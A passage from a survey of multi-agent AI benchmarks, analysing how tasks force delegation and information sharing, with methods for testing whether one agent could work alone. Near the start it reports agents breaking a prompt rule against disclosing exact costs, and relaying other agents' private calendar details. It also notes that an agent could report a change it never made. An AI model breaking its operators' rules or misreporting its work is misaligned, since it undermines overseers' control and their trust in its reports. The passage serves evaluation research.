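Zou and colleagues enforce these limits in the harness, so an agent cannot see a calendar it isn't meant to see, even if it ignores its instructions. The prompt adds other rules that agents can break, including a ban on sharing exact costs. In an earlier set of 504 games with 36,858 messages, Zou and colleagues counted 797 disclosures of exact costs, 712 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

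Agents have to reveal something in order to agree on a slot, so Zou and colleagues also measure how much they reveal. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a given slot on another agent's calendar is available, which represents complete uncertainty. If b_k is its belief about slot k after the messages, the disclosure is

Σ_k |b_k − 0.5|.

To measure disclosure by language models, Zou and colleagues ask each agent after every round how its beliefs about the other calendars have changed. They count only changes towards the truth, treat the largest possible change as one slot, and subtract five slots for necessary communication. When moving any errand carried the same penalty, Llama 4 Maverick disclosed an average of 5.3 slots beyond those five and scheduled 77% of its meetings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed 19.2 and scheduled 90%. Qwen 3.6 Plus scheduled more than either, 93%, and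 disclosed 10.5. Newer models may behave differently.

Simple programs without a language model give a clearer test of whether the hidden information matters. One program, in which participants reveal the cost of every slot, scheduled all the meetings. Another, tuned to disclose as little as possible, scheduled 46% of them. The second program did worse partly because it gave up its search early, but the gap still suggests that agents need to learn about one another's calendars to do well.

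The maze task splits information more simply, by giving each of two agents a partial map. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. Both agents see the start and the goal, and their maps combine into a complete one. They have to agree on each move before making it, but they can describe the maze however they like. HiddenBench similarly splits the facts behind a group decision.

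Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from 2025 or earlier. About a third did markedly worse when a single agent received two partial maps instead of one complete map. Almost all did even worse when two copies of the model received one partial map each. The total information was the same, so the second drop came from having to exchange it and agree on a route. In one conversation, the agents exchanged the missing information but misunderstood it, because a grok-3 agent gave positions as row and column and its partner read them as column and row.

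This weakness was not universal. GPT-5 lost almost nothing when working with a copy of itself, even on mazes of ten by ten cells.

Missing information and missing permission also differ in how long they last. OpenAI's o3 often began by sending its entire partial map. If its partner replied with the other half, either agent could plan the whole route alone, and the second agent was still needed only because both had to agree on each move. Exchanging messages does not give an agent a permission it lacks. Even if the HR agent learns everything about the Northfield record, it must still ask customer support to edit it.

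One withheld fact can force one exchange, but probably not a long collaboration. To force more exchanges, a benchmark builder can introduce new facts during the task, as CalBench does with new meetings, or require several changes that no single agent is able to make alone.

### Leaks through files and conversations

An agent may not need to ask another agent for a fact if it can find that fact in a shared place. In EntCollabBench, one agent could write a fact in a shared document, and another could later read it with an ordinary tool call. A count of delegations would not include this exchange.

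An agent may also have access to the withheld fact from the start. For example, if an old note on the Northfield record already names the account manager's successor, the customer-support agent doesn't need HR for the name, even though it can't open the HR file. A builder can catch simple cases by searching for the withheld value in every file and record that an agent can read, but a search for exact words will miss a paraphrase or a clue.

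An agent can also learn about a calendar without contacting its owner, if another agent passes the information on. In the earlier CalBench games, Zou and colleagues found many messages in which one agent told another about a third agent's errands or costs. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for 678 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 516. A task may therefore force agents to communicate without forcing any particular pair to do so.

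Shared message history can undo file permissions. If the Planner opens the specification and the harness adds the result to a conversation that every role can see, the Executor can read the text even though it cannot open the file. Sharing the history also makes the team more like the setup in which Jiawei Xu and colleagues showed that one model can imitate several by playing each role in turn.

TeamBench's third condition, with separate tools and a shared history, might have shown how much this matters, but Kim and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. A usage limit interrupted the Gemini runs, leaving only 102 of the 150 planned runs valid. The pass rate was 48.0% of the valid runs, or 32.7% if the missing runs are counted as failures.

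### Guesses, known facts and memorized answers

An Executor that picked one of the three file layouts at random would be right a third of the time, as would the robot choosing among three coloured blocks. In the mazes, a hidden cell has roughly a 70% chance of being open, so a route through four hidden cells has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of being clear if we treat the cells as independent. An agent can improve its odds by choosing a route with fewer hidden cells. Davidson and colleagues also give credit for partial progress, so an agent that guesses wrong near the end may still score well.

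Some TeamBench tasks discourage guessing by including plausible but wrong content in the workspace. An Executor that guesses from what it sees will tend to make the wrong choice more often than one that picks at random.

CalBench allows a more exact calculation. With T slots and M meetings, there are T!/(T − M)! ways to give each meeting a different slot. If F of them satisfy all the calendars, the fraction that works is

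d = F / (T!/(T − M)!).

For 16 slots and five meetings, the denominator is 524,160. Zou and colleagues use d to sort tasks by difficulty, but d also gives the chance that a randomly chosen schedule would work. A builder could use it to reject tasks that are too easy to solve by guessing.

Models may also know the withheld fact from training. The projects in TeamBench include Django and NumPy, whose bug discussions and fixes are public. If a model has learned the fix, hiding the discussion from the Executor withholds nothing useful. Similarly, the approval rules in EntCollabBench come from GitLab's public handbook and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, so a starting agent might know enough to judge a case without consulting the legal agent. It would still have to delegate because the scoring requires the legal agent's own decision, but the delegation might add no knowledge.

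Once a benchmark is public, its answers can enter training data too. Seeded generators reduce this risk by producing new variants of a task. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same variant. TeamBench's generators change details such as configuration values, field names and bug locations. Kim and colleagues publish the variants from seeds 0 to 2 and reserve seeds 5 and above for a hidden leaderboard.

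Kim and colleagues compared public and reserved variants of 50 tasks. In 72% of cases, every file was different, yet the average similarity was 0.71 (1 means identical). A model that had memorized an old value would probably get the new one wrong, but it might still remember what kind of requirement the specification contains. They accept that new seeds do not remove this deeper contamination.

A generator must also avoid producing impossible tasks. CalBench's generator first chooses a hidden schedule that works, then fills the calendars around it, leaving enough free slots for any errands that have to move. Evaluators can therefore generate new tasks and know that agents can solve them. Davidson and colleagues also generate their mazes at random, using fixed seeds so that different models face the same ones.

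Yu and colleagues have published EntCollabBench's tasks with their answer keys. A model that had memorized a key would still have to call another agent, but it wouldn't have to work out which one to call or what to send, so its score could rise without any improvement in its ability to coordinate.

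## How many delegations should a task force?

Withholding a single tool or fact can be enough to make one delegation necessary. Yu and colleagues require each multi-step task in EntCollabBench to include at least three delegations between agents across its stages. They write that this ensures the task "cannot be reduced to sequential tool calls by a single agent".

The rule doesn't guarantee that, because it counts scripted delegations, meaning those written into the instruction or the reference trajectory. Only forced delegations matter here, meaning those the agents need in order to reach the required result. One forced delegation is enough to stop the starting agent from working alone, as in the Northfield task, which has only one delegation but which neither agent can finish by itself. Scripted delegations don't ensure this, however many there are. Suppose the HR agent also had the customer-support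 agent's permissions and was instructed to ask three colleagues to check its work. The log would show three delegations, although the HR agent could have made every required change itself.

### Counting forced delegations

A reference trajectory mixes both kinds of delegation, so a builder has to get the count from the permissions instead:

1. List the changes to records that the task requires, and any facts that an agent has to look up.
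2. For each item, list the agents whose permissions cover it.
3. Note which agent the harness starts in each stage.
4. Find the smallest group of other agents that can handle everything the starting agent cannot.

In symbols, let P(c) be the set of agents that can handle item c, let s be the starting agent, and let H be a group of helpers. The count is

F(s) = the smallest |H| such that P(c) ∩ (H ∪ {s}) ≠ ∅ for every item c.

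A helper acts only when another agent calls it, so each member of H requires at least one delegation. For a staged task, the builder works out F for each stage and adds the results. Finding the smallest group is hard in general, but with eleven agents and a fixed starting agent there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so a program can try them all.

F is a lower bound on the number of calls. Suppose customer support has to open a case, HR has to put the case number in an employee's file, and customer support then has to copy HR's reference onto the case. If HR starts, it needs only customer support's help but has to call customer support twice. A team also needs extra calls if one agent can reach another only through a third.

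To test whether any agent could do the whole task alone, the builder repeats the same calculation with each agent in turn as s. If F(s) is at least 1 for every agent, none can finish alone. If F(s) is 0 for some agent, the task forces a delegation only when the harness starts a different agent.

### The count for a three-stage task

In the task that aligns HR and IT procedures, the count gives this result:

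| Stage | Starting agent | Required changes it cannot make | Scripted delegations | Forced delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge base specialist | None | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | IT service desk | None | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | HR specialist | Update to customer case 27 | 1 | 1 |

The harness itself starts the second and third agents, so only the update to the customer case depends on a delegation. This is an inference from the printed summary of the task and the published list of each agent's tools. Yu and colleagues do not report this figure, but their released trajectories give the exact tool for every step and can be used to check it.

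The other three-stage workflow printed in full, about an escalated customer case, has the same pattern. The change engineer creates an incident and a change record, customer support updates the case, and the collaboration specialist sends an email and arranges a meeting. Each agent can do this work itself. But the collaboration specialist must also get a customer-service article updated and linked to the case, and it has to delegate this because it has no access to that system. Again, three delegations are scripted and one is forced. In both tasks the forced delegation comes in the last stage, where staged workflows most often fail.

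Dividing the first task into stages lowers the number of delegations it forces. If the harness sent the whole job to the knowledge base specialist in one instruction, that agent would have to get an incident, an HR case and a customer case updated. The number of delegations this would force depends on what the specialist can do in the three systems that hold those records. The list of agents gives it "kb tools" there, which suggests that it can edit only articles, but its prompt describes the access as "primarily" for articles, which leaves open whether it can edit other records.

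| Forced delegations | Specialist can edit only articles | Specialist can edit any record in the three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Three instructions, as in EntCollabBench | 1 | 1 |
| One instruction, sent to the specialist | 3 | 0 |

If the specialist can edit only articles, the underlying job forces three delegations, and the harness removes two of them by starting the next agents itself. If the specialist can edit any record, it could do the whole job alone, and the staged version would force its one delegation only because the harness starts the HR specialist in stage 3.

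The approval tasks force more delegations. In the three-stage case about contractors, an IT purchase and prohibited payments, the starting agents must obtain five decisions from the approval agents. All five delegations are necessary because the harness never starts an approval agent and only the specialist named for a decision can issue it, though each delegation only passes on a request.

### When colleagues share tools

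The more agents that can make a change, the easier it is to complete a task without delegating. The collaboration specialist has only the email, calendar, chat and file tools that all eight agents outside the approval centre have, so none of them needs to call it to send a message or book a meeting. The two IT agents share the ticket system, and the developer and the tester share Gitea, a service for storing and reviewing code. A developer told to ask the tester for a checklist file could therefore create the file itself.

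An agent told to delegate only work outside its responsibilities is following its prompt when it sends its own email, but the answer key may require it to ask the collaboration specialist to send it. Yu and colleagues describe failed runs of this kind, in which agents from HR and IT did not call the collaboration specialist "as required by the reference trajectory".

Some of those calls may be necessary for another reason. Several printed tasks require the email to come from Olivia Chen, the collaboration specialist in the simulated company. When an agent tried to send mail from an account that wasn't its own, the email server refused. Although all eight agents can send email, only one can send it from her address. A builder therefore has to list the agents that can make the exact change required, including details such as the sender, not just those with the right tool.

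In the task about incident INC_051, the starting agent, evidently one of the two in IT, is told to call three colleagues, but the task may force only two delegations. The HR changes force one, and the email from Olivia Chen forces another. The remaining request, to update an IT help article, forces a delegation only if the IT agents lack the tool for editing the article, even though they already work in the system that stores it.

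Shared tools also limit how many delegations a builder can force. EntCollabBench has four core business systems, for IT, HR, customer service and code. If tool access is the only reason to delegate, a workflow with one instruction can force at most three delegations when the starting agent can fully use one of those systems, and four when it can use none. To force more, the builder has to require particular senders, add approvals, or make agents return to the same colleague.

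A builder can also force a delegation between two agents with the same tools by adding a rule that separates their roles. For example, a developer that may not approve its own code needs the tester to approve it, even though both can use Gitea.

### Three ways to count to three

A total count leaves out how the delegations are connected. These patterns all satisfy a rule of at least three:

| Pattern | Delegations | Depth | Helpers |
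|---|---|---|---|
| HR calls customer support three times | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| HR calls customer support, then IT, then the developer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| HR calls customer support, which calls IT, which calls the developer | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Depth is the number of delegations between the starting agent and the last agent in a chain. EntCollabBench caps depth at three but doesn't cap the total number of delegations, so a starting agent can make many separate ones. The five delegations in the approval case involve three approval agents at a depth of one.

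Repeated calls to one colleague test whether an agent can follow up and correct a request. Calls to several colleagues test whether it can divide the work and combine the results. In a deep chain, the starting agent never speaks to the agent that does the final step, so each agent along the way has to pass on the details accurately. A benchmark meant to test one of these abilities should set a minimum for the matching column.

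### What more delegations can test

One forced delegation tests whether an agent can find the right colleague and send a complete request. With two or more, details can also get lost as agents pass the request along. *AgentCollabBench*, a set of 900 tasks in software engineering, computer operations and data engineering, focuses on this kind of loss. Some of its tasks test whether a constraint survives pressure from other agents. If one agent drops the constraint, the final output may still look correct, so checking only the result can miss the error.

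More delegations also make order matter more. In one EntCollabBench run, an agent asked the tester to change a file on a code branch that did not exist yet. The tester failed, and the first agent then created the branch but never resent the request. A task with a single delegation could contain the same ordering problem, but a longer task can contain several, and an early mistake in it affects more of the later work.

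That run also failed as a test of recovery, the ability to notice a problem and fix it. Another agent asked a colleague to write a help article but left out the text. The colleague asked for it, and the delegating agent stopped without answering. The prompts may discourage recovery, because they tell agents not to ask again after a colleague's error unless they can supply more information. But in both cases the delegating agent had new information to give or could have looked for it.

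Which abilities a task tests depends on how its delegations relate to one another. Three unrelated requests repeat much the same test. Two requests can test more if the second needs an identifier that the first produced.

### What they cost

Each additional delegation is another chance to fail. If an agent handles each one correctly with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, its probability of completing a task with k delegations is p^k. An agent that handles 90% of delegations correctly then completes 73% of tasks with three delegations and 35% of tasks with ten.

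Requiring more delegations per task can help a benchmark separate strong models. Two models with success rates of 95% and 90% per delegation are five points apart on tasks with one delegation, 13 points apart with three and 25 points apart with ten. For weaker models, ten is far too many. Models with rates of 70% and 60% are also about 13 points apart with three delegations, but with ten they complete only 3% and 1% of tasks, so the benchmark barely separates them.

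The independence assumption is pessimistic. In APIFlow-Bench, models completed long chains much more often than it predicts. But the calculation still shows that no single number of delegations suits every model, and that the useful number rises as models improve.

More delegations usually mean more tokens, because each agent reads its own instructions, tool descriptions and messages. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read an average of about 305,000 tokens on a workflow with one instruction and 2.3 million on a staged one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 743,000 and 4.0 million. The staged workflows were different tasks, so the extra delegations may explain only part of the increase.

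Although the staged tasks have a minimum of three delegations, they weren't always harder than the workflows with one instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 50% of the staged tasks and 42.5% of the workflows, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50% and 61%. This mixed result makes sense if most of the scripted delegations aren't forced and the harness supplies the details for each stage.

Time limits also restrict how many delegations a task can require. EntCollabBench allows 400 seconds for a call between agents and 1,000 seconds for a task, so three consecutive calls of 350 seconds each would exceed the task limit. A nested chain has even less time, because the first caller's 400 seconds must cover everything further down the chain. A benchmark that requires many delegations within short time limits may measure speed.

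### How much do the agents have to tell one another?

Counting delegations gives a request with one fact the same weight as a request with fifty. Communication complexity, a theory dating to a 1979 paper by Andrew Yao, instead measures how many bits several parties must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input.

If one agent must tell another which of 500 employees will take over an account, the message must carry log₂ 500, or about nine, bits. Other tasks need far more, such as when two agents each hold a file of n bits and must determine with certainty whether the files are identical. There are 2ⁿ possible pairs of identical files. If the agents always exchanged fewer than n bits, there would be fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations, so two of those pairs, (x, x) and (y, y), would produce the same one. The pair (x, y) would then produce it as well, because each agent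 sees only its own file and the messages, and the agents would wrongly conclude that x and y were identical. The agents must therefore exchange at least n bits in the worst case, whatever method they use.

*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to sort 30 tasks into three levels. It splits the input evenly among 2 to 100 agents and gives them no special roles. A run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer.

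| Level | Example | Best pattern | How communication grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: aggregation | Find the largest number | Everyone reports to one agent | In proportion to N |
| II: mesh | Compute running totals | Each agent passes a result to its neighbour | In proportion to N |
| III: global shuffle | Sort all the numbers | Any agent may need data from any other | Between N log N and N² |

Suppose agent A holds 9 and 2, B holds 7 and 1, and C holds 8 and 3. They can find the largest number in four messages. B sends 7 and C sends 8 to A, which compares them with its 9 and sends the answer back to both.

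For running totals, A computes 9 and 11 and sends 11 to B. B computes 18 and 19 and sends 19 to C, which computes 27 and 30. Two messages are enough, but B has to wait for A, and C for B. In Silo-Bench, a message sent in one round arrives in the next, so a chain of 100 agents needs 99 rounds of messages. Finding the largest number takes two rounds of messages whatever the size of the team, because the agents can all send their reports at once. Levels I and II therefore need similar amounts of communication but differ in depth.

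Each agent needs the others' data to sort the numbers, because any number may belong anywhere in the list. If each of the three agents sends its pair to the other two, they send six messages in total. A team of ten would send 90, and a team of 100 would send 9,900.

B and C could instead send their numbers to A, which could sort them and send the full list back. This takes four messages, as many as finding the largest number, but the replies are longer. Across a large team, the total amount of data still grows roughly with N² because every agent must end up with the whole list.

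An agent can often combine three requests to one colleague into a single long request, so requiring a minimum number of delegations may not make it communicate more. The forced delegation in the HR and IT task has to convey five things about the customer case: its number, priority, status, assignee and reason for escalation. A builder could report how many such values must pass between agents, to show how much they have to communicate, alongside the number of forced delegations, to show how often one agent has to hand work to another.

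### Plans, teams and rounds

Other benchmarks describe coordination by the size or shape of a good team effort. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) write a delegation plan for each task that they think would benefit from one. A main agent assigns work to sub-agents in waves. The sub-agents in a wave work at the same time, and the next wave starts when they have all finished.

One task asks for a spreadsheet and a presentation about recent research on language models. The plan has three waves:

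- Two sub-agents read a guide to writing surveys and search for suitable papers.
- Five sub-agents read one paper each.
- Two sub-agents create the spreadsheet and the presentation.

Between waves, the main agent chooses the five papers and combines the notes. The plan has nine delegations, all at a depth of one. The number of waves indicates how much of the work must happen in sequence, which the number of delegations does not.

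None of the nine is forced, because Ding and colleagues give the single agent in their comparison all the tools for the task. They choose plans that let sub-agents work in parallel and keep long search results out of the main agent's memory. They label 89 of their 166 tasks as needing delegation, but by this they mean that delegation should make the work more efficient. Tasks that only involve reading average 8.6 sub-agents in one wave, against 2.3 for tasks that only involve writing, because many agents can read separate sources at once.

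Parallel work also changes how long a task takes. Ding and colleagues count the main agent's steps and add, for each wave of sub-agents, only the steps of the slowest one. Five parallel sub-agents that take ten steps each therefore add ten steps, not fifty. One poorly chosen delegation can cancel this advantage. In a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly used five sub-agents to search for papers, then assigned a sixth to write the report. The sixth took 70 steps and the team's total was 97, while a single agent needed only 51 for the whole task.

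AgentWorld, the game benchmark by Shu and colleagues, describes its tasks by team size and length. Each task has 3 to 20 agents and allows 25 to 55 rounds. Of the 100 main tasks, 45 have three agents. The agents coordinate by chatting and handing over items, so an evaluator has no delegation tool calls to count.

A task with a large team doesn't necessarily need every member. In one task, ten agents mine ore and coal, smelt them into iron bars and forge weapons. If one miner could gather all the materials and one smith could make all the weapons, the job would need three agents and two handovers. The others would mainly help the team finish in time. The number of rounds isn't a minimum either, because Shu and colleagues set it by watching how long two models took in pilot runs and choosing a limit that was demanding but feasible.

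They also use a language model to trace which actions contributed to a success. Starting from the final action, the model works backwards through the rounds and marks each action that made a later one possible. In a run of a small crafting task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, including two transfers of logs from a lumberjack to other players. This shows which handovers mattered in that run, but not whether the team could have succeeded without them, which the count of forced delegations is meant to determine.

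### Changing the number while keeping the task

None of these studies varies how many delegations a task requires while keeping the task otherwise the same. Silo-Bench changes the number of agents, but the total input grows with the team, so each agent's share stays constant. Shu and colleagues cut the limit from 50 rounds to 10 on the same 35 tasks, which reduced the time available without changing how many delegations the tasks required. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 54% to 37%.

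MS-Eval comes closest, because Ding and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without delegation. In one condition, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the delegation plans and told it to follow them. On the tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Their figures imply that, on the tasks it completed, it needed about 13% fewer steps, with parallel work counted as above, but cost about 3.2 times as much. The tasks didn't require delegation in either condition, though, so the result concerns the value of optional delegation.

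A direct experiment would be fairly easy to build from the HR and IT task. The builder would put the whole job into one instruction for the knowledge base specialist, leave out the requests to call particular colleagues, and at first let the specialist edit only articles. This version forces three delegations. Giving the specialist full access to the IT system reduces the number to two, adding the HR system reduces it to one, and adding the customer-service system reduces it to zero. The instruction, the records and the correct final state would be the same in all four versions. The specialist would do more of the work itself as its access grew, so the builder would need to check that any change in the success rate did not come from the heavier workload.

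## How do evaluators test whether one agent could solve the task alone?

Counting forced delegations from the permissions leads to a prediction that a given agent cannot finish the task alone. Evaluators can test it by letting the agent try. A full test takes two kinds of run:

- In a restricted solo run, an agent keeps its own tools and information but cannot delegate. It should fail.
- In a full-access solo run, one agent receives all the tools and information of the team. It should succeed.

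In the restricted run of the Northfield task, the builder removes the HR agent's tool for sending requests. They then repeat the run with the customer-support agent, because a task requires a team only if every agent fails alone. In the full-access run, one agent can edit both the employee file and the customer record.

An agent with restricted access may fail because the task is broken or the model is too weak, rather than because it lacks access. A successful run with full access rules out those other explanations by showing that the goal is reachable, that the grader accepts a correct result, and that the model has the skill to produce one. If the two runs differ only in access, the missing access must have caused the failure.

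| Restricted run | Full-access run | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent needs access that it lacks |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | One agent can do the job |
| Fails | Fails | The task is too hard, too long or broken, so the test shows nothing about access |
| Succeeds | Fails | The runs differ in something besides access |

### A group decision with private facts

HiddenBench, introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), uses both kinds of run to select its tasks. The tasks adapt the hidden profile, a type of group decision that social psychologists have studied since 1985. Each group member receives a set of shared facts and some private ones. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. Nobody tells them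 that their information differs.

In one task, four agents lead a village that must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know these seven facts:

- A bridge leads to West City.
- A tunnel leads to East Town.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill.
- West City has hotels with supplies.
- East Town has shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy.
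- A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

Agents 1 and 2 can work out together that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 can work out together that fire has cut off the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, whose driveway is still open. But an agent with only the shared facts and one private fact has little reason to choose North Hill, because it looks like the worst of the three places.

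On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly only 0.8% of the time before any discussion, and people 12.5%. A random choice among the three options would be right 33% of the time. Both groups did worse than chance because the shared facts led most of them to the wrong options. With all the facts, GPT-4.1 was right 73% of the time and people 60%.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. They ran each candidate in ten sessions where the agents had all the facts and ten where the facts were divided among them, and recorded the agents' answers before any discussion. They kept a task if accuracy was at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with partial facts, and 57 candidates passed. They also included three tasks of their own and five from studies of human groups, for a total of 65.

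Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on the 65 tasks. Before discussion, agents with only some of the facts were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Groups averaged only 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The single-agent scores ranged from 44% for the weakest model to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the weakest model's groups may fail as much from poor reasoning as from poor communication.

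A full-access run also doesn't show whether the team could succeed, because the single agent never has to send a message. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 of the tasks by automatically including everything each agent knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% in GPT-4.1 groups and from 17% to 98% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The channel could therefore carry the information the agents needed, and they had failed because they didn't share it.

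### What the filter can miss

A 20% limit on average accuracy can still let one agent answer correctly most of the time. Four agents in ten sessions give 40 answers, so the limit allows eight correct ones. If all eight came from the same agent, that agent would be right in eight of the ten sessions, and the task would hardly need a group. A builder can avoid this by applying the limit to each agent separately.

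The filter also doesn't test whether every agent is needed. The task-writing instructions told GPT-4.1 to make a "missing-piece check" as it wrote: removing any one private fact should leave the answer uncertain. But the filter only compares having all the facts with having one agent's share, so some of the 57 tasks may need only two or three of the four agents. Running a single agent with every fact except one would identify those tasks.

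Finally, a score below chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the agent falling for the misleading facts. An agent that chose at random would score 33% and exceed the 20% limit without learning anything new. An agent that had noticed how these tasks work could reject the option that looks best, guess between the other two, and be right half the time.

### TeamBench's five conditions

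TeamBench, which keeps its Planner, Executor and Verifier in separate containers, runs the same task under five conditions:

| Condition | Agents | Who can read the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent with full access | That agent |
| Restricted | One agent with the Executor's tools | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, Executor and Verifier | Planner and Verifier |
| Team without planning | Executor and Verifier | Verifier |
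| Team without evaluation | Planner and Executor | Planner |

The Executor is the right agent to test in the restricted run. The Planner and the Verifier don't have permission to edit code, so evaluators already know that neither could do the job alone.

Kim and colleagues combine three of these scores in their Teamwork Necessity Index:

index = (team − restricted) / max(0.05, solo − restricted)

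Each score is the share of the grader's checks that the result passes. The numerator is how much the team's score exceeds the restricted agent's, and the denominator is how much full access raises a single agent's score. An index of 1 means that the team scores as high as a single agent with full access. The denominator has a minimum of 0.05, which keeps the index from becoming very large when the two solo scores are almost equal.

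One TeamBench task has three plausible file layouts, only one of which is right. The restricted agent scored 0.10, the full-access agent 0.45 and the team 1.00, so the index is 0.90 / 0.35, or about 2.57. Kim and colleagues report 2.00 for this task, which doesn't match their formula. The full-access agent did poorly because it spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the project.

The table compares this task with a bug from the web framework Django and two invented cases:

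| Task | Restricted | Solo | Team | Solo − restricted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three file layouts | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.57 |
| Django bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented: the Planner never sends the key requirement | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Invented: a second agent catches a few slips | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 4 |

The Django bug and the silent Planner's task both have an index of zero, for opposite reasons. Hiding the specification made no difference to the score on the Django bug, so there is no sign that its Executor needed help. In the silent Planner's task, hiding the specification lowered the score by 0.80 points, so the Executor badly needed it. The index is zero only because the team failed to pass the specification on.

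The index therefore measures how much of the gap a team recovers, despite the word "necessity" in its name. In the last row, it reaches 4 even though the restricted agent could do most of the work. Kim and colleagues exclude such tasks when summarizing the index by requiring a gap above 0.05. The gap itself, which is the solo score minus the restricted score, is better evidence that an agent needs what the restriction removed.

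Using Gemini 3 Flash, evaluators sorted 155 tasks into 15 with a high index, 39 where the team helped, 62 where it made little difference and 39 where it hurt. More than 15 of the tasks may require teamwork, because the labels describe how well one model's teams did, and the 39 tasks where the team hurt may include some that no single role could finish.

Across 472 task-model pairs, the team's advantage over the solo agent tended to be smaller when the gap was larger (a correlation of −0.45). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a lucky solo run both widens the gap and reduces the team's advantage. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a team's advantage as evidence that the task requires a team.

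### When less access gives a better score

On TeamBench's 90 leaderboard tasks, the restricted agent often did as well as the one with full access. Seven of the 13 models passed at least as many tasks without the specification as with it:

| Model | Solo | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% |

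Extra information cannot make a task impossible, so something else must have held the solo agents back. A long specification may have distracted them or used up their turns. The solo agent also has to certify its own work, although Kim and colleagues count a run as passed if it fails only that check. Whatever the reason, the leaderboard is weak evidence that its tasks generally need a second agent. This fits the doubts about the tasks based on GitHub bug reports.

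Weak instructions can also hold an agent back. Kim and colleagues tested this for the solo agent on 28 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. Telling it to plan before acting lowered its average score from 0.70 to 0.64, and having it read and implement the specification in separate phases left the score at 0.70. They report no similar attempt to improve the restricted agent. Such attempts matter more for that agent, because its run is meant to show that it cannot succeed, and its failure is poor evidence of that if evaluators have made little effort to help it succeed.

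They also looked for proof that the leaderboard tasks could be solved. For 58 of the 90, they found an earlier run by a language model whose result the grader accepted. The other 32 may well be solvable, and an agent had come close on several. But until someone solves one of these tasks, a failed restricted run on it provides no evidence about teamwork.

### How much does a failed run show?

An agent that fails a task ten times out of ten may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%.

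| Runs, all failed | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Runs of the same agent on the same task may not be independent. TeamBench and EntCollabBench both set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so ten runs may be nearly identical. Evaluators can give the agent more distinct chances to succeed by changing the names, values and order of the records between runs.

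Adding up failures across tasks doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that fails all 1,000 runs spread evenly over 100 tasks has a very low average success rate. But it has tried each task only ten times, so it could still have a fair chance of solving one or two of them.

Filtering many candidate tasks also lets some through by chance. Suppose a filter records one answer from each of ten sessions and keeps a task if at most two answers are correct. A task whose true solve rate is 30% would pass this filter 38% of the time. Likewise, a task with a true full-access solve rate of 70% has a 38% chance of reaching a threshold of eight correct answers in ten. A builder who screens hundreds of candidates will keep some that don't belong, and should retest the chosen tasks with new runs.

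Even if a model fails a task many times, those failures are evidence only about that model. Li and colleagues filtered their tasks with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that many others have since overtaken. A newer model might infer a missing fact, find an unexpected route through the tools, or recognize that a scenario is misleading. It might also have seen the answers in training, since Li and colleagues have published the tasks. A builder therefore has to repeat the filter on each new generation of models.

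### Proof from the permissions

A task needs a team if each agent lacks permission to make at least one of the required changes. A proof based on these permissions stays valid as models improve, because a stronger model gains no new tools.

Access rules prove that one agent couldn't solve the task alone only if the software blocks every forbidden call and the builder has found every tool that could make the required change. The grader must also check the change itself, since an agent may be able to write a convincing report without making it.

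Restricted solo runs are a good way to test these assumptions. One real success is enough to show that a task doesn't need a team, although repeated failures can't prove that it does. After a success, the builder should be able to use the log of that run to find what they overlooked, such as a shared tool, a readable file or a grader that is too lenient.

The limit on guessing gives a similar guarantee when an agent lacks information. A builder can write several versions of a task that look the same to the agent under test but have different answers. In the evacuation task, the builder could keep agent 1's facts fixed and change what the other three know, so that the right place is North Hill in one version, East Town in another and West City in the third. Agent 1's average accuracy across the three versions then can't exceed one in three, even if it always rejects the most attractive option.

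### Does EntCollabBench run either test?

Yu and colleagues used the full team of agents in all their main experiments and report neither kind of solo run among them. They base their claim that a single agent cannot complete the multi-step tasks on the fact that each task has at least three scripted delegations.

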